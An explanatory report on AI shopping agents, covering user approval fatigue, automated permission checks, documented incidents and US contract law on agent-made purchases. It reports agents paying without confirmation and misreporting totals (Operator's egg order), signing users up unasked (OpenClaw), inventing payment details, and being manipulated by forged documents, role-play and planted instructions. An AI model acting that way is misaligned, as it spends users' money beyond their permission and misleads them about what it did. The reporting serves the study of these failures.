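How much a confirmation helps depends on d, the share of errors that users spot when the agent asks. If an agent would otherwise make b harmful errors per 100 tasks, and it asks in a share r of those cases, the number left is

b × (1 − r × d).

Operator's results, described in the previous section, give b = 5 and r = 0.92. If the user spots every mistake she is asked to approve (d = 1), 0.4 errors remain per 100 tasks. If she spots half (d = 0.5), 2.7 remain. These figures are only an illustration, because the two inputs come from different test sets, one of everyday prompts and one of risky actions. But if the user spots only half the mistakes, an agent that always asked would still leave 2.5 errors, so more reliable asking would gain little by itself.

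### What a 97% approval rate proves

The largest body of data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which for a long time asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

Neither number proves that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of the prompts, but so could someone who approves almost everything without reading. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests they can be critical when they have something worth reading. But users may reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch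 either.

To measure how often users catch mistakes when asked to approve an action, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

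With d at 0.136, the formula leaves 4.4 of the five errors, so confirmations would achieve almost nothing. Users would probably catch more mistakes in purchases, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and a line of code is harder to judge than "Pay 400 dollars". On the other hand, people tend to be more careful than usual when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing these prompts with its own automated check, so an independent replication would be useful.

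The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a signal that keeps repeating without consequence. After 50 harmless prompts, a user has learned that clicking "approve" is safe, and the next prompt looks the same as the others. Security researchers called this approval fatigue before the term spread to agents, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). But testers who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, which could explain some of the fall.

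### Users who switch the questions off

A user tired of prompts can also stop them from appearing. Anthropic measured this in a February 2026 study of agents in use. The study drew on Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that other companies' software made through Anthropic's public API. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data and no person read it.

New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports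 a similar range of habits among 17 experienced developers, who set limits beforehand, planned together with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result.

Letting an agent work and interrupting it when needed is reasonable for programming, because a developer can test the code before releasing it. It works less well for payments, because interrupting the agent after it presses "Buy" is too late. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, so more frequent interruptions don't necessarily mean that users are stopping dangerous actions more often.

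In the same study, Anthropic classed only 0.8% of tool calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible call could be higher. If an agent needs 125 calls to book a trip and only the payment is irreversible, 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but every booking includes one. Nearly half of the calls in the sample were for software engineering, and an agent that mostly shops would presumably make a higher share of irreversible calls. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 73% of calls, which it treats as an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

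By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to decide (some reports fit both). Automatic approval is common in these accidents, but a collection of accidents can't show how often it leads to one.

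Warning users about the dangers of agents may not make them review actions more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers who use coding agents, and 73% of them knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice. After adjusting for how much and how long people had used agents, those who knew of one had 2.76 times the odds of approving actions without close review, compared with those who didn't. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show that this knowledge causes carelessness.

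### Experiments with people supervising agents

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest experiment on everyday errands. In it, 248 participants supervised an agent through six simulated tasks, including paying a credit card bill, exchanging currency and booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action as it came up, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

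Three of the six plans contained flaws, and most participants trusted the flawed plans anyway. Among participants who could not edit, between 3% and 21% distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task and the group. Being able to edit did not make participants' trust more accurate. Supervision also made little difference to the results overall. The agent completed 54% of tasks correctly when participants had no control and 56% when they controlled both stages, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

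Involving users helped on some tasks and hurt on others, which the averages don't show. When planning a trip to Japan, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who checked each action got the trip right about 22% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who didn't. But when setting an alarm, the agent started with a correct plan, and success fell from 95% to 75% when participants could edit it, in the groups where the agent then ran on its own. Participants who were more involved also reported a heavier mental load.

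The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old, and nobody's own money was at stake. One of the flaws was also rather technical. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped one of the transactions. Although the tutorial had explained this rule, many attentive people would still miss the flaw.

Users of Microsoft's research agent Magentic-UI can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve risky actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) checked the outcomes when twelve people familiar with agents used it for three jobs at once. Together, person and agent got one of nine pizza orders wrong, along with five of ten recipe collections and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

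In the faulty pizza order, the agent's log recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two. The participant read the log and believed it. In six aquarium cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website and remarked that this defeated the point, but decided to trust it.

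Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new review screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve new participants used both the old and new screens to judge finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers. Accuracy was 72.9% with the old screen and 77.1% with the new. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each screen, and that the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. With the new screen, they found errors in 230 seconds on average, down from 271. But they were also more confident when they missed an error, rating their confidence at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 on the old screen.

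People achieved a d of about 0.54 after the researchers had told them to look for errors, allowed about five minutes for each task and let them search the web. Twenty-four judgements are a small sample, and the tasks involved answering questions rather than making purchases. Still, an ordinary user who glances at a prompt on her phone has less time and less reason to be suspicious.

### Fewer and better-chosen questions

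The most obvious remedy for habituation is to ask users less often. Magentic-UI sorts actions into three groups. The agent never needs approval for some, such as scrolling, and always needs it for others, such as uploading a file. For actions that might need approval, such as clicking a button, a second model decides whether to ask the user.

The twelve participants interviewed for *Magentic-UI* (2025) broadly agreed on which actions should need approval. Four mentioned payments, and one each mentioned emails and subscriptions. Six thought adding an item to a cart didn't need approval. Four wanted to be able to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting an action. The interviews covered preferences, and nobody tested whether participants caught more mistakes when they saw fewer prompts. Anthropic's decline from 17% to 5% is better evidence that they would.

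Asking for approval less often helps only up to a point. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare, critical cases in which their judgement matters most. A user who sees one question a month will not have grown used to approving requests, but she may have forgotten what the agent is working on, so the question must include enough context for someone who has not been following.

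Saving all approvals for one review at the end doesn't solve the problem. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight participants disliked confirming only after the agent had finished, because they then had to retrace the whole run to find where it had gone wrong. A final review also comes too late for irreversible actions. Batching works better at the start. Two of the Magentic-UI participants asked for clarifying questions in one interruption instead of several, and Claude Code's users reject far more plans than single commands. But a user asked to approve ten payments at once may check the first two and approve the rest.

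### What a confirmation screen should show

Many prompts give the user nothing to check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found designs that ask little more than "Allow this action?", which leaves people guessing. Most of the approval prompts in products showed a raw command on a single line. A purchase is easier to present, because a handful of facts would expose most of the mistakes described so far:

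| Line on the screen | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|
| Name and web address of the seller | A payment to a fake shop, or to a supplier with a similar name |
| Total, currency and any later charges | An extra that the site ticked in advance; a free trial that renews |
| Dates and quantity | The wrong night; two rooms instead of one |
| Last day for cancelling | A non-refundable rate |
| What the agent assumed | A room for Tuesday night when the meeting starts at nine that morning |

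The final line matters because the booking can be useless even if every other line is correct. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's second study praised the list of assumptions and sometimes used it to find errors. The product should copy the other facts from the checkout page, not from the agent's account of what it did. Otherwise, the user could approve an order for three items when the cart contains only two.

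*Shall We Approve?* (2026) offers some support for showing an action's effects, though it tested automated reviewers, not people. In one of its tests, each dangerous programming task had a harmless twin with an identical request and command. Reviewers that read only the command's text blocked both alike. A reviewer that first ran the command and looked at what had changed completed the most dangerous tasks safely and blocked only 1% of the harmless twins. Nobody can try out a payment this way, so a dry run of a purchase has to stop at the checkout page.

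Better screens can also mislead users, a risk the Microsoft experiment exposed. A list with green ticks looks as if somebody has checked it, but in that experiment the ticks came from the agent's own record, even where the record was wrong. A payment screen should therefore show the facts and let the user judge whether they match what she intended.

### A delay before sending

A product can also hold an email for a few minutes after the user or the agent presses "Send". During that time, the user can cancel it without the recipient ever knowing. This protects people who notice a mistake just after approving the email, without asking them another question.

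None of these studies tested such a delay, so the case for it rests on reasoning. It helps only if the user looks again in time, so it does little for an agent that works overnight. A longer delay gives the user more time to catch a mistake but makes the agent too slow for urgent messages. For purchases, the product would have to delay placing the order, and the fare may rise or the last room may sell in the meantime.

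### Leaving routine approvals to software

Anthropic addresses this by having a second model do most of the approving. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, this automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the tester approved and missed six that the tester refused. Combining the check with the testers' inattentive review would have blocked only slightly more, about 90%.

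The check performed less well on real mistakes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. The check let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions, a rate low enough that most users would seldom notice.

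In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It treated something earlier in the conversation, such as a request to "clean up" or permission for a similar action, as approval for the new action. This is a problem for purchases, which often depend entirely on whether the user agreed to the particular supplier, price and date, and only she knows that. Software could approve the routine steps and leave her only a few payments and messages to review, which she might then read. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

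In late October 2026, Anthropic began making this mode the default in most of its Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, not just in the programming tool where it had gathered the data. An email that accepts the wrong quotation is harder to catch than a command that deletes a database, because it looks like an ordinary email, while almost any reviewer would see that the command is dangerous.

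## What unwanted purchases, sales and sign-ups have agents made?

In February 2025, soon after OpenAI released Operator, the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". In under ten minutes, it skipped the confirmation step and bought a dozen for $31.43. Fowler reconstructed what happened in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025).

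Operator needed Fowler's logins to search grocery delivery services. He supplied them without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, and Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

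The eggs cost 13.19 dollars, more than twice the price on the first site. Delivery, service and bag fees added 12.24 dollars, and Operator paid a 3-dollar tip and a 3-dollar priority fee. It declined an Instacart membership. Afterwards it reported the purchase but gave the total as 19.68 dollars instead of 31.43, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees.

The agent chose badly, paid without asking and then misreported the price. Paying without asking did the most damage, because Fowler had not wanted to buy anything and would have stopped the order even if a prompt had shown him the wrong total. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why the agent "occasionally" skipped confirmations, and it promised stricter requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. Such lapses also occurred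 in OpenAI's own test, in which Operator missed about one in twelve required confirmations.

Fowler had delegated only the search. Most people would apparently do the same, so an agent that treats a request to find something as permission to buy it will misjudge most users. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

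In another test, Fowler asked Operator for a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one at 13 dollars a month. The page offered a plan that cost 13 dollars less than the 68 he was paying, but Operator had missed the minus sign. Asking him to confirm a switch to the 13-dollar plan might have made things worse, because he could have agreed to a price that didn't exist. When he asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator got it right and also found that the price would rise by 16 dollars after an introductory period.

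### A dating profile that nobody asked for

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, set up OpenClaw as a personal assistant. OpenClaw is an agent that users download, connect to a model such as ChatGPT and instruct through WhatsApp or Telegram. Luo told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. According to *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, the agent then created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their users, and began screening possible dates.

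The instruction was loose enough to cover a dating site, but the agent wrongly assumed that Luo would want to join one. He said that he was looking for love, but that the profile didn't show who he really was. Agents on the site can make matches, send messages and send tips, so an unwanted account there could lead to unwanted messages and spending. The agent could have named the site and asked Luo before signing up, and he could have answered in seconds.

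The evidence for the egg purchase is stronger than for Luo's case. Fowler had an alert from his card company, an itemised bill, a photograph of the carton and an admission from OpenAI. AFP had Luo's own account of what he told the agent, which may leave out an important detail. AFP also mentions other OpenClaw users who found the experience chaotic, but it doesn't give their instructions or the sums involved, so it is unclear which step failed.

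Public databases of AI incidents don't necessarily add independent evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records the egg purchase based only on Fowler's column. Databases can also obscure who did what. AFP found a popular MoltMatch profile with photographs of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no AI agent and had never agreed to appear there. An academic told AFP that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake social media account that used her photographs. But the AI-written summary in OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) attributes the use of the photographs to OpenClaw.

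### Shops run by Claude

Experiments can follow an agent over weeks and record everything it does. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Its principal was the shop's owner, and the customers were third parties. People restocked the fridge, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler.

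Claudius lost money, and its steepest loss came from a craze for metal cubes. It bought many of them and sold them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without researching them. Customers also persuaded it to give them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

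Claudius also made errors that nobody had persuaded it to make. For a time, it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. This was arguably worse than the discounts, since a customer who followed the instructions could have sent money to a stranger. Claudius even claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address, to sign a contract with Andon Labs.

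Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. A person still had to handle every purchase because Claudius could not pay suppliers itself. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

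Anthropic considers the required checks among the most useful changes. It is less sure about the manager it added, a second agent called Seymour Cash. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. This weakness could affect any product in which one model approves another's actions. Some of the improvement came from customers, who had grown tired of pressing for deals.

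The newer models could still make commitments they shouldn't. An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price now for onions he would buy in January. Cash, another agent, proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents each, or 260 dollars. If the market price rose, the shop would pay him the difference, and if it fell, he would pay the shop. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. Another time, an employee reported shoplifting, and Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for 10 dollars an hour. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was well below California's minimum, and again a bystander happened to notice the problem.

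### The Wall Street Journal's vending machine

Anthropic also lent the shop to The Wall Street Journal for three weeks in late 2025. According to Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, the shop's agent, Claudius, first ran on the older Sonnet 3.7 and resisted demands from a few of her colleagues. Then almost 70 journalists joined the conversation. One sent more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all. Another cited an invented company rule to make it stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

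The newsroom then got Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour Cash in charge. The pair rejected price cuts and special requests for a while. Then a journalist produced a forged company document and board minutes purporting to suspend Cash's power to approve decisions and end all sales for profit. Cash accepted them, and everything was free again.

These journalists were trying to break the shop, as Anthropic had hoped they would. Anthropic said that the model had fewer safeguards than the version its customers use, and that the long conversation may have made it lose track of its instructions. The trial therefore doesn't show how a shop would fare with ordinary customers. But some customers of a public shop would also try to exploit it, and more would probably try once they heard about a free PlayStation.

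### When agents bargain for both sides

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude buy and sell personal belongings for them. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone, an arrangement Anthropic does not recommend for real use. In the market where people actually carried out the deals, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

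Most participants were satisfied, but one found when he collected his purchase that his agent had bought the same model of snowboard he already had. The agent had correctly inferred his taste from a short interview but had no way to check what he owned.

Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of the market. In two of them, a random half of the participants had Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Among 161 items that sold in at least two versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle from a Haiku seller in one version and $65 for the same bicycle from an Opus seller in another.

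The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, though an average near the middle could hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, a split that could easily be due to chance.

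Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. The model mattered more than the instructions, and many users of a consumer product may not know which model they are using.

### Simulated buyers

Simulations let researchers repeat the same purchase under different conditions. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent had to search, ask questions, collect offers and pay for one.

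They scored each purchase as

utility = V × F − P,

where P is the price, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and V is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a meal normally costs 20 dollars, so that V is 40. Buying it for 18 dollars at a suitable restaurant scores 22. Buying it for 15 dollars at a restaurant without outdoor seating scores −15, because the customer has paid for something she can't use.

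When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility for customers. With an ordinary search tool, going from three results to 100 lowered that total by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed.

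The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In a related test of search order, the competing businesses were identical. If they were also identical here, customers lost nothing when agents took the first offer, and the result doesn't measure how much the tendency could harm them. In a real market, though, a business could exploit it by replying quickly with a poor offer.

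Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the agents with false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or planted instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and planted instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, although the same model accepted forged board minutes in the newsroom. The manipulation in the simulation was in a fixed business description, whereas the journalists could see what failed and try something else, so a model that resists a dishonest advertisement may still give in to a persistent customer.

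### Agents that spend over the limit

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep to a budget when they negotiate. Nine models, paired with one another as buyers and sellers, negotiated over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Only the seller knew the wholesale price, and the buyer had one of five budgets. For a product that retails for 1,000 dollars and wholesales for 700, the budgets would be 1,200, 1,000, 850, 700 and 560 dollars. A buyer with 560 dollars should walk away, because the seller must not sell at a loss.

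All the models sometimes exceeded budgets set below the retail price, but none exceeded a budget at or above it. Across all five budgets, the rate of overspending was 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 6.25% for GPT-3.5, and 2.18% for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall, but it overspent more often (2.73%) than the smaller GPT-4o-mini (0.36%).

A generous budget caused a different problem. The instructions told buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it as soon as the seller asked. The seller could then quote a price near 1,200 dollars for the 1,000-dollar product, and some buyers accepted. Even buyers that didn't overpay bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and the average discount varied by almost nine percentage points between budgets. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the real limit in a program outside the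 model and giving the model only a lower target price.

Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers using weak models paid sellers using strong models up to about 2% more than buyers using strong models did. The average deal in that comparison was worth about 1.4 million dollars, so the figure mostly reflects house sales and is weak evidence about groceries. Project Deal is better evidence for everyday purchases, because people actually exchanged the goods.

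### Which check fits which failure?

Sorting the cases by what went wrong helps to show which safeguard might have worked.

| What went wrong | Example | Check that might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't ask | Operator buys eggs | A program that holds every payment until the user approves |
| It assumed too much about what the user wanted | A dating profile; a second snowboard | A question that names the site or item |
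| The other side persuaded it | A free PlayStation; repeated discounts | Price limits that a conversation can't change |
| It acted on false facts | An invented Venmo account; a missed minus sign | Payment details and prices copied directly from the source |
| It ignored the budget | A deal above the buyer's limit | A program that compares the price with the limit |

The categories overlap. Claudius sold cubes at a loss partly because customers pressed it for low prices and partly because it hadn't checked what the cubes cost. Showing it the cost removes only the second reason.

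Asking the user to confirm would have helped much more with some of these failures than with others. The snowboard's owner would have recognised the mistake immediately. But someone whose Haiku agent was about to sell a bicycle for 38 dollars would probably have approved the sale, because she couldn't have known from the screen that another agent would get 65. To recognise the bad price, she would have needed to see the prices of similar sales.

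### How common are such failures now?

The published cases don't show how often agents make unwanted purchases, because nobody knows how many purchases went well. Suppose people give agents a million shopping tasks a month. If one in 10,000 ends in an unwanted purchase, there are 100 cases like Fowler's each month, and at one in 100 there are 10,000. A single newspaper column is consistent with either rate, and columnists have much less reason to write about an agent that finds cheap eggs and stops. On the other hand, many people may never notice a small charge or a free trial that renews, particularly if the agent reports the wrong total.

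Some of the older results probably no longer apply. In OpenAI's tests, its 2026 models nearly always asked before paying, though even GPT-6 Astra sometimes paid without permission in deliberately difficult tasks. The results of Project Vend's second phase superseded much of the first. In the negotiation study, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the DeepSeek models never paid more than the retail price, so only weaker models were still making that mistake in 2025. The preference for the first offer is harder to attribute to old models, because Sonnet 4.5, among the strongest tested, chose the first offer 100% of the time in some conditions.

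Work from 2026 suggests that agents still have trouble with budgets, sometimes by spending too little. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on 291 shopping tasks. When the user asked to spend "around" some amount, 36% of the agents' baskets fell below the acceptable range, and overspending was much rarer. The agents seem to have treated an approximate target as a maximum. A user who asks for a gift of around 100 dollars may be embarrassed by a much cheaper one, but she can usually add to it, whereas she may not be able to recover money that an agent has overspent.

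Dishonest sellers remain a more serious problem. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) gave agents digital wallets to buy financial data, one request at a time. The seller kept each completed payment even if the agent later corrected its work. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. An agent that paid twice could still give its user a correct answer, so the user would have to check the payment record to discover the extra payment.

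## Who is bound by what an AI agent or chatbot agrees to?

If an agent accepts a non-refundable hotel rate that its user never saw, the hotel can usually hold the user to it. Most American states, Singapore's courts and a model law that the United Nations recommends to its members start from the position that the program is a tool, and that what it accepts counts as accepted by the person who used it. To get out of the booking, the user generally has to show a mistake of a kind the law recognises, and any approval they gave beforehand may count against them.

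### A tool in law, not an agent

In ordinary American law, an agent is someone, such as an estate agent or a purchasing manager, who acts for another person under that person's control and can change that person's legal position. An agent must be a person or a legal entity such as a company. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, therefore classes a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This means an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense.

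A human agent binds her principal if she has actual or apparent authority, as defined in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*. She has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has told or shown her, that the principal wants her to take the action. She has apparent authority when the other side reasonably believes that she may act, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

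Suppose Geoffrey Fowler, the columnist whose AI agent, Operator, bought eggs for 31 dollars, had instead sent a human assistant to ask what eggs cost, and the assistant had bought some on credit. The assistant would have had no actual authority to buy them, but the shop could still charge Fowler if he had led it to believe that the assistant bought things for him. Otherwise, the shop would have to pursue the assistant. It can't pursue Operator, because Operator owns nothing and nobody can sue it.

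*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists and lawyers have both thought hard about incomplete instructions, but that computer scientists have neglected an agent's loyalty and its dealings with third parties, both of which are central to agency law. The egg seller was such a third party. It received an order from a logged-in customer with a saved card and had no obvious way of knowing that he had asked the agent only for prices.

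### How a program forms a contract in the United States

American states had laws on automated orders long before language models. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, is the main example. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Proskauer in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

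UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Its drafters had in mind an online bookshop that takes orders automatically and a car maker's computer that orders parts when stock runs low. They called such a program a tool and reasoned that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results, because the tool has no will of its own. They also foresaw programs that learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition to account for them.

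Two electronic agents can form a contract under section 14 even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a person can form one too. Texas has enacted this rule almost word for word in its Business and Commerce Code, under *Automated Transaction*. So if a traveller's agent in Texas arranges a late checkout with a hotel's chatbot, neither side can escape the agreement merely because no human was watching. In the drafters' view, the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine.

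Section 14 leaves the terms of a contract to ordinary law, so automating a contract does not remove its other legal defects. For example, the shopkeeping agent Claudius was ready to lock in a price for January's onions, but the deal would have been illegal under the Onion Futures Act.

Before anyone is bound, the seller has to connect the program's act to a particular person, a step lawyers call attribution. Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the drafters' comment, includes acts of the person's electronic agent. The seller can prove the connection in any way, for example by showing that the order came through the customer's login. The customer can respond with evidence of forgery.

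The federal E-SIGN Act (*Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*) has a similar rule, which a seller in New York could use. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define when an action is attributable, so courts must look to other law to decide.

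Fowler's eggs are a difficult case for both Acts. The seller can argue that Fowler started the tool, gave it his login and must accept the result. Fowler can reply that the drafters' example is a computer programmed to order goods "within particular parameters", whereas Operator had no instruction to order anything. The seller's argument is probably stronger, because the order looked normal from the outside.

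Prompt injection makes attribution even harder. If planted text on a web page causes the agent to order a television, the order comes from the user's own agent and login, but a stranger chose it. The user would argue that this is closer to forgery than to misconfiguring a tool.

### When the agent clicks "I agree"

UETA's drafters considered a person who sees a website's conditions, clicks "agree" and downloads information. They thought the click should bind her because she was free to refuse and knew what clicking would do. When her agent clicks instead, she may not know that there were any conditions. Section 14 still allows a contract to form when no individual has reviewed its terms, so not having read the conditions is a weak excuse.

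She has better arguments about notice and intent. *Challenging Electronic Assent*, the National Consumer Law Center's guide for lawyers, explains that an electronic act counts as agreement under state versions of UETA only if someone did it intending to agree, and that the party enforcing the terms must prove the agreement. It also cites a court's view that clicking a button lacks the "solemnity" of signing a document.

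A user who tells her agent to open an account with a booking site presumably intends to accept the ordinary terms an account requires. It is harder to infer that she intended to accept a subscription that renews every month, particularly if the site mentioned the renewal in small grey type. But most people never read the terms, while an agent may have processed the whole page, and the seller could use the agent's log against her to show that it received the renewal clause.

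Private limits on an agent give the user little protection against the seller. Suppose she caps a trip at 4,000 dollars and the agent spends 4,060. An employer who secretly limits a purchasing manager's spending can still be bound by a larger order if the supplier reasonably believed that the manager had authority. A court would probably treat the software agent the same way, because the hotel it booked couldn't see the cap. The user would have a much stronger case if the hotel had received a signed record of the limit.

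### Ten phone cases instead of one

Section 10 of UETA lets individuals cancel the effect of some mistakes. For example, a shopper might type 10 instead of 1 when ordering a phone case on a website that gives her no chance to check the order. She can cancel its effect if she promptly tells the shop that she made an error and did not mean to be bound, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and has not benefited from them. She should therefore not use any of the ten cases, even the one she wanted. The shop's terms cannot remove this right. West Virginia's version is in the West Virginia Code's *Effect of change or error*.

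If she asks her agent for one phone case and it orders ten, the right does not apply, because it covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another person's electronic agent. She made no error, and the only electronic agent she dealt with was her own. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws confirmed this narrow reading in its comments, which limit the right to human error and leave an electronic agent's error to other rules.

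She could argue that if the agent's order is legally hers, its mistake should be hers too. This is a fair point about consistency, but it conflicts with the wording and the comment. The drafters described a similar case, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own computer system changes the number to 1,000. They called that a change, not an error by the buyer, and the right covers only errors.

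Even if a court accepted her argument, she would probably lose against most large shops. The right does not apply if the seller's system gave an opportunity to correct the error, and the drafters give a confirmation screen as an example. A typical checkout page shows "10 phone cases" before the final click. Only the agent saw that page, but section 10 does not require the seller to make sure that a human sees it.

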